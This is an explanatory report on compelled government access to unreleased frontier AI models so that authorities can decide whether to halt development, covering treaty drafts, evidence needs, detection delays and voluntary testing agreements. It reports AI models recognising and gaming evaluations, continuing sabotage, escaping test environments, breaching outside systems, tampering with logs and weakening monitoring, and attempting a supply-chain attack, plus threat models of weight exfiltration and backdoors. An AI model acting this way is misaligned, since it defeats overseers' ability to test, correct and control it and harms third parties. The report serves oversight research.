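# Compelled government access to unreleased frontier AI models for deciding whether to halt development

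## Halt determinations and the access they assume

Compelled government access to unreleased frontier AI models means that the law obliges developers to open their most advanced systems to inspection by public examiners, with penalties for refusal. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and an unreleased one is not yet available to customers or the public. Several proposed treaties and laws depend on this access because they would let a public body issue a halt determination, a formal finding that obliges a developer to stop training or using a model. The proposals are mostly meant to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

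A body with the power to halt development can judge only what it can see, and governments now see mostly what developers agree to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release but has no legal power to make a company share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. What access would a government need to be able to compel before anyone could use a power to halt development?

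### One model, from training to release

To build a new frontier model, a developer collects and cleans a very large amount of data and then begins pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns the patterns in them. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A computation that produces a model or a new version of one is called a training run. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint much as they would test a finished model, so an inspector can examine one long before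 release.

Pre-training produces a base model, which the developer refines in post-training. Staff may train it further on specialised material or use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. An inspector who examined only the base model would therefore miss much of what the finished model can do. Engineers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan ahead and act in the world.

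Often the developer's own staff use the model first, which is called internal deployment, and some models never go beyond it. Release comes last, when customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, or download the weights if the developer publishes them. Evaluation before release is called pre-deployment testing. It has been the main work of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, which have relied on agreements with developers for access. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with an institute of this type. When an institute receives a model shortly before release, training may already be over and the company may have been using the model for some time.

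Loss of control is harder to define than any of these stages. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether because people ceded control passively or because the systems undermined it. A halt that waited until this higher bar was met would come too late to help, so an authority has to act on earlier signs. The Singapore Consensus describes the signs available so far as evidence about component capabilities, which falls short of showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.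 It also recommends that assessors study propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses such capabilities when it has them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in 2024. States would agree in advance to pause AI once AI safety institutes determine that its risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable, as the group recalls in its announcement *new ai safety treaty paper out*.

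The treaty follows the logic of an if-then commitment, which a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes as a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and development or release will be delayed until they are, if necessary. At that time, most such commitments were voluntary company policies, and the company's own testers generally decided whether a model had the capability. The treaty would give that decision to public institutes.

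*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea. Scholefield and Barten belong to the Observatory, and Martin is an independent researcher. Their treaty would begin oversight above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More computation tends to bring more capability, and officials can measure it, so the threshold works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The paper gives no figure. The earlier treaty proposals it reviews put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The institutes would choose the number, revise it and decide how to count computation, and they could add other measures.

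Above the threshold, a developer would face audits of its models, its information security and its governance. Model audits consist of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The institutes or other public bodies must do some of the evaluations. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits. Governance auditors would check whether the developer has sound procedures for managing risk and a culture that puts safety first. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the authors think it could not be effective without both the United States and China.

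The access clause would give public evaluators "grey or white box access" during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Black-box access only lets an examiner use the model as a customer would and study its answers. Full white-box access includes the weights, the activations (the signals inside the network as it runs), the gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights) and the right to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls somewhere between the two.

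So examination would start before training ended, and examiners would see more than the model's answers. But because the clause offers grey-box and white-box access as alternatives, a developer that exposed a few internal readings and one that opened up everything could both claim to comply. The provisions set no maximum gap between inspections. They also don't address internal deployment, which matters for a model that has finished training and is in daily use inside the company. Nor do they specify whether evaluators may read the developer's own test results or question its staff, though governance auditors would presumably do some of both.

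The paper also places the burden of proof inconsistently. It says an institute should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause arises when an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institute. If the evaluators remain unsure about a model, neither test is met.

That may well be the common case. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous. They suggest that institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that risks stay below a stated level. As a precedent, they cite the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor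 core below one in 10,000 per year, but they propose no equivalent number for AI.

### Article IV of the draft superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a stricter design. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft, meant only as an illustration, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Its Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but would not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP.

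The agency's inspection powers apply to training runs in the band in between. A state must report each run to the agency before it starts, provide all the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend its review. During the run, the agency may monitor progress and obtain checkpoints on request, including the final model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue.

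Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised the text and tightened the terms of entry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors from the United States and from China would be physically present at the training facility, and both would have to approve a run in writing before it began. Silence would no longer count as consent. Training code could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. This last restriction is an example of what arms-control specialists call managed access, which lets inspectors check a specific fact without exposing unrelated secrets.

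According to their notes, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. New frontier models would thus be prohibited because of the size of their training runs, regardless of what an inspector might find, and the agency's rights to checkpoints and pauses would apply mainly to smaller models.

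Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred limits based on what a model can do. They chose limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For the same reason, they reject waiting to pause later, since an authority that waits for evidence may act too late. They accept that their ban gives up benefits from more capable AI. A conditional treaty keeps those benefits but requires much more information. An authority enforcing a ban on size needs to know how many chips are running, for how long and on what kind of work, while one enforcing a conditional halt needs to know what the model can do.

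Even where Article IV provides for inspection, it leaves gaps that a conditional treaty would have to fill. The agency has a strong right to obtain checkpoints on request, but it must know when to ask, and the drafters left the details of monitoring to an annex that is not yet written. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the revised agreement, also describes checkpoint requests as optional. The pause order covers training, so it would not apply to a dangerous model already in internal deployment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of a trained model would take more invasive measures.

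### Seeing, judging and stopping

Discussions of a halt often conflate three separate powers: obtaining the model and other information relevant to the risk early enough to matter, deciding against some standard whether the danger is too great, and issuing a binding order to stop. With a company's consent, the UK AISI can examine a model and judge the danger, but it cannot order a halt. An agency that could legally order a pause but had no right to inspect would have to act on whatever the developer chose to send, and a developer with something to hide would send little.

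The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew much the same distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed separate gaps in the UK's arrangements: no statutory power to gain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found that the UK has no definition of acceptable risk, so anyone judging a model's risk has no standard to measure it against. It observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. Greater access alone would not provide that guarantee.

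The treaty drafts divide these powers in different ways. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes with authority to pause development, but under the provisions the institutes make findings and the states parties enforce them. A government that disliked a finding against its leading company could therefore delay enforcing it. In the revised MIRI agreement, a technical body both makes the finding and gives the order, but each member of the council above it, at first only the United States and China, can veto its decisions, including, as written, a pause. The original draft has the agency give the order, but Article IV does not specify which of the agency's organs would issue it.

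Handovers also involve a detection delay, the time between a model crossing a danger threshold and the authority's decision about it. If examiners receive a checkpoint every T weeks, need E weeks to test it and then D weeks to decide, a model that crosses the threshold just after one checkpoint can go without a decision for up to T + E + D weeks. With a checkpoint every four weeks, three weeks of testing and one of deliberation, the worst case is eight weeks, and some pre-training runs may be over by then.

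Continuous access, which lasts throughout training and internal deployment, brings T close to zero. One way to provide it is an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the developer with standing access to its systems and staff. Continuous access does not shorten the time needed for testing and deciding. The sum also holds only if the tests work. A model may show evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be undergoing a test, and this can change how it behaves. If a dangerous model appears harmless at every inspection, the delay has no upper limit.

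## What an evaluator must see before it can call a halt

A public body that orders a halt will have to justify it to courts, other governments and the company concerned, so it makes sense to plan inspections by first asking what evidence would justify one. Luca Righetti recommends this approach for tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Scholefield and colleagues, he would first choose a result that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public to pause development, such as a randomised trial in which a model enabled non-experts to make a biological weapon. He would then design practical tests that come as close to it as possible.

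Nobody can safely stage a loss of control and count how often it happens, so an authority would have to build its case from separate facts: that the model could evade human control, that nobody can rely on its good behaviour, that it works in a setting where it could do harm, and that stopping it would not leave an equally dangerous run going elsewhere. Six kinds of evidence bear on these facts.

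| Evidence | What a halt finding takes from it | Access that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at successive checkpoints | Whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and roughly when | Queries, with firmer results from fine-tuning |
| Share of the developer's AI research that AI does | How soon the next threshold may come, and how much of the work people still check | Company records and staff |
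| Models running internally, their scale and permissions | What a dangerous model could reach now, and what an order must switch off | Company records and staff |
| Incident and monitoring records | How models behave when something goes wrong, and whether safeguards catch it | Company records and staff |
| Evidence about the model's aims | Whether good behaviour in tests is likely to last | Weights and internals, plus training data |
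| Full account of computing use | Whether another run continues out of sight | Company records, with outside checks |

An evaluator who can only query a model has black-box access, while examining its weights and internals requires grey-box or white-box access. Even all of a model's weights would not show an auditor where the company is using it. Company records and staff can provide information that model files don't contain, such as logs, source code and explanations from the people who did the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to source code, training data and internal test results as "outside-the-box", separate from the black-box to white-box scale.

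### Capability and the pace of research

Capability tests on checkpoints require the least access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes checkpoints as black-box access, since an examiner only needs to send tasks to the saved copy and score the answers. The same class includes a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and the option to turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Without these, a low score could mean that the model cannot do a task or that it declined to. Fine-tuning on the examiner's own data requires deeper access and gives a better upper bound on the model's abilities, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

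A single score shows at best whether a model is above a threshold on the day of the test. To decide on a halt during training, an authority needs scores from a series of checkpoints, so that it can estimate when the model crossed the threshold and how fast its scores are changing. Even a series may give little warning. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, slow change across earlier checkpoints would be falsely reassuring, and the authority would have to test often.

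Examiners also need time with each model. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

An authority can learn little from capability scores about how much of a developer's research its models already do. It needs to know because AI that speeds up AI research brings the next threshold closer, and because people may check less of the work as models do more of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered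 anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

External tests show more mixed results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's did.

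These results can all be true, because models may be poor at choosing research directions and still save a company a lot of time on code and experiments. But an authority that relied on benchmarks could err badly in either direction, so it would need company records showing which experiments models designed or ran, what share of the results people reviewed, and how much of the company's progress came from more computing power. Staff would have to explain those records, since an evaluator can't tell from a log of code changes who had the idea.

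### Models at work inside the company

Research on internal deployment has grown quickly since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer that found apparently no governance of this stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says developers use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. It also counts as internal use cases where staff run models already on the market with fewer safety filters, wider access or extra capabilities, which an inventory limited to unreleased models would miss.

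The danger from an unreleased model depends heavily on the permissions it has inside the company. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined six ways in which internal use could lead to serious harm. The model might quietly underperform across safety research, or undermine particular safety projects. It might plant backdoors in code to help later models, or poison their training data. It might copy its own weights out of the company and operate independently, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside. Poisoning training data requires write access to it, and escape requires access to the weights and a route out of the network. Two companies running equally capable models could therefore face very different risks if they grant different permissions.

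Britain's AISI has tested for some of this behaviour by placing models in scenarios where they acted as research agents inside a frontier developer. When a scenario began partway through an act of sabotage by the model, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI urges caution with these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise tests, and staged scenarios don't measure how often models would do this in ordinary work. But a company that runs thousands of agents at once would often encounter behaviour that is rare in any one of them, so an authority needs to know the scale of use as well as the agents' permissions.

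*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers cannot see enough to measure or govern the risks of internal deployment, and proposes what developers should include in public documents and in confidential reports to regulators. A halt would require more than a report because an order to stop using a model has to identify every place where the model runs. Examiners would therefore have to compare the company's inventory with its access logs and question the engineers who grant permissions.

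Incident records show how models behave when things do not go as planned. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Staff discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when they were assembling transcripts to share with METR and found a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

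Anthropic was looking for incidents and was willing to publish them, but it took about seven months to find one, and did so while preparing files for an outside reader. In its September 2026 *System Card* for two new models, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the recent incidents. An authority that saw only capability scores would have had no reason to make that change.

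The terms of access determine how much an examiner can learn from an incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the inquiry that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

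Policies and summaries are a weak substitute for this kind of material. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors with restricted access can give assurance about what a policy is meant to do, but need interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to give assurance that it works. Examiners also need to know that the logs are intact. OpenAI reported that some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its recorded reasoning.

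### Ruling out a hidden run

All of this evidence concerns models that the authority already knows about. A developer could comply with an order to stop one training run while continuing a similar run at another site. To rule that out, the authority needs a full account of computing use on every chip the developer owns or rents. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and the developer has to explain all of it as training, experiments, internal use or service to customers.

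Even a small gap in a developer's account of its chip use could hide a large training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its account leaves 5% of them, or 10.8 million, unexplained. By Scher and colleagues' figures for the same chip, 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours, so the unexplained hours would be enough for a run of almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

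The authority would also have to settle what counts as training. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether compute thresholds should cover only pre-training or also include later improvement and use of the model. For a halt, the wider count is safer, because a company that stopped pre-training could still make the same model more capable through reinforcement learning. Most of the information about compute use would come from the developer's own records, so examiners would need to check them against sources the developer doesn't control, such as electricity readings and cloud providers' invoices.

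### Why tests of behaviour may not suffice

In 2024, before the current generation of models, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which doesn't let auditors look inside a model. They found black-box methods unreliable for detecting hidden backdoors and for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has since given examiners a more serious reason to distrust good behaviour.

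The main recent evidence comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The institute tracked several properties during its pre-deployment testing that let a human or another AI system catch a model doing something undesirable. One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. In another, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. They also looked at whether models considered that they might be being tested.

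In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its conduct matches its developer's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The mathematics results suggest that such remarks may become less useful as a warning that a model suspects a test. Without visible working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Recent models were better than older ones at omitting content on request, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they omit content unprompted.

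The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed its behaviour, and studies of that effect differ even on its direction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing passages in which o3 recognised a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, so in this experiment recognising a test made o3 look safer than it was.

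OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially, with the correct purpose and a false one moving them in opposite directions. This makes the Mythos 5.2 finding more troubling, because a model that suspects it is in an alignment evaluation has guessed the purpose of the test as well as the fact that it is being tested.

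A model's belief that its situation is unreal does not excuse bad conduct. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that compromises targets through software they rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

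Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, so an authority can't simply allow a margin for it. Examiners need to measure the effect for each model, which requires access to its internals. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview gives an idea of what they might find. Using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, the company detected unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time, according to Apollo Research. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

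Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure counts transcripts in which an AI judge, using readings of the model's internal activity, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. It is a narrower measure than AISI's 96%, which came from different tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Examiners with access to the same readings could try to measure that effect themselves.

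Training data, like internal activity, can provide evidence about a model's aims. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Training records show which behaviour the developer rewarded, so an examiner can look for ways the model might have earned the reward without acquiring the intended aim.

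The paper's own experiments suggest that the depth of access should depend on the question. They tested automated auditors with varying access, numbers of queries and computing power. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In spotting lies by four open-weight language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could read produced most of the improvement, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training. More computing power continued to help. These simulations used small classifiers and models well below the frontier, so they do not establish how much an examiner of a new Claude or GPT model would need. But they are evidence against assuming that an authority with all the weights has all it needs.

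Apollo Research asks for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's internal activations and any tool the developer's own staff use to suppress test awareness. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from these terms, but its parity rule is a sensible minimum. Under that rule, outside examiners would get whatever kinds of access the company's internal tests relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it. Examiners would also have to inspect the testing tools. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research group IAPS, developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the infrastructure for their own evaluations, which a misaligned model could sabotage.

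Internal readings can also miss deception. A probe detects patterns that resemble the examples its makers trained it on, and an unfamiliar form of deception may not resemble them. An authority would have a stronger case if internal readings, behaviour across many tests and the record of real incidents all supported the same conclusion.

### How late a finding would come

Even accurate evidence is of little use if it arrives after the danger. The detection delay, which is the wait for the next test plus the time to test and decide, can differ by months depending on whether evaluators test the model in a late window or at regular checkpoints.

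In a hypothetical case, a model crosses a danger threshold 60 days before its training ends, and the developer plans to release it 90 days after training. If examiners get access 30 days before release, a window like the one in the US order on frontier models, they first see the model 120 days after it crossed the threshold. If testing takes 10 days and the decision takes another 7, the decision comes 137 days after the crossing. For the last 77 of those days, the company could be using the finished model internally.

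Suppose examiners test a checkpoint every 14 days. The worst-case delay is then 14 + 10 + 7 = 31 days, so the authority could stop the run 29 days before training would have ended.

If testing took as long as 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the authority with the 30-day window would decide 155 days after the crossing, five days after the planned release. Testing at regular checkpoints would bring a decision within 49 days, still before the end of training.

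How much a delay matters depends on how fast models improve. If capability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a delay of t days. With a doubling time of 120 days, it grows about 2.2-fold in 137 days and 1.2-fold in 31.

The 120 days come from METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks models can complete by how long they take people. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America summarises the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgment.

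The doubling time appears fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put growth over the 137-day delay between 2.1-fold and 2.4-fold, and leave growth over 31 days at about 1.2-fold.

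A real acceleration would make a larger difference. METR's estimate for Anthropic is of the company's overall progress and may not apply to task length, but it gives a range to try.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Growth over 137 days | Growth over 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month doubling | 120 days | 2.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1.3 times as fast | 92 days | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 4.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
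| Three times as fast | 40 days | 10.7-fold | 1.7-fold |

The faster progress is, the further a model can pass the threshold while an authority waits for the window before release. At three times the pace, a model examined only in that window could be at more than ten times the threshold by the time of the decision, while frequent testing would keep it below twice the threshold.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would move the level by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that is about 144 days of progress, slightly more than the whole delay in the late-window example. An authority that set its danger threshold as a task length could therefore misjudge by nearly five months when a model crossed it. More frequent access cannot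 correct a badly calibrated threshold, though it gives the authority more chances to notice other warning signs.

### The trouble with early checkpoints

Developers can reasonably object to testing throughout training because scores from the middle of pre-training may be misleading. A checkpoint from that stage has not learned to follow instructions reliably, so it may score low on tasks that the model will be able to do after further training. Scores may also swing from one checkpoint to the next, and an authority that acted on a high score that was a fluke could stop a harmless run at great expense.

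The risk of false alarms grows with the number of tests. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each test and examiners test eight checkpoints during a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%, assuming independent errors. Requiring failures at two checkpoints in a row lowers that chance to below 2%. Waiting for the second checkpoint adds 14 days to the worst-case delay, for a total of 45 days, which is still a third of the delay under the late window. Real errors would not be fully independent, because a flaw in a test can affect every checkpoint, so the improvement would be smaller. Requiring two failures would also let development of some dangerous models continue for longer.

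An authority could respond to a first alarming result without ordering a halt. It might fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint to see what further training would bring out, ask for the developer's own results and schedule the next test sooner. It should be especially wary of a reassuring early score, because later training can add abilities that the checkpoint lacks. A dangerous result that examiners can reproduce, however, shows that even the unfinished model already has the ability.

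Late testing has a similar weakness. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so that evaluators receive a different version from the one customers get. An authority with a series of checkpoints could at least see how much the model was changing and test it again.

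## What voluntary testing agreements have delivered since 2024

Britain began testing unreleased models by agreement shortly before the United States did. In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before launch, and UK AISI shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. That August the US institute, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

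*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, does not specify the depth of access, and sets no consequence for a company that withdraws. A developer could provide a model a few days before launch, limit testers to ordinary queries, ignore their findings, and still comply with the published terms.

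### What the early tests changed

The two institutes soon began testing models together. In November 2024 they reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its October release. They measured its biological and cyber abilities and its skill at software and AI development. The American institute also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. A second joint report, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. On a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes had limited time for both tests, called their findings preliminary, and had no say over whether either model was released.

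In 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and continued to test it after release. Its staff found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, which let them take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the model that did not refuse harmful requests and let it read the reasoning of the system that screens for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

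Companies benefit from this arrangement because skilled testers find flaws at no charge and the companies decide what to repair. The results are less useful to an authority considering a halt, because most of these tests examined how people could misuse or attack a system. The tests of AI development skill came closest to addressing loss of control, since a model with that skill could speed up the arrival of more dangerous ones. UK AISI has since tested for loss of control more directly, with sabotage scenarios and an alignment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. The results are among the best public evidence about how models behave when they could act against their developers. This work also depended on a company's willingness to share its models.

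### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first memoranda. The agreements also cover assessment after release, and the announcement does not break down the total, so far fewer tests may have come early enough to influence a release.

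Developers "frequently", though not always, supply CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. This is deeper access than the 2024 announcement promised, and companies provided it without a legal order.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Officials can check a model against secret knowledge of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks, which no company could do alone. But classification makes the results harder to use in a decision to halt development, because the authority would have to defend its finding to a court, and probably to other governments, without showing them the evidence.

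NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The purposes it lists do not include deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop.

### Section 3 of the June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that remains the main federal text on testing before release. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could share such models with the government.

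The order assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role in Section 3, although CAISI has more experience testing frontier models. This division makes sense for a policy about hacking, but a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its supervisors could fall below the threshold.

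Under the White House order's framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model the day before that release would still comply, and it is hard to say what would count as late.

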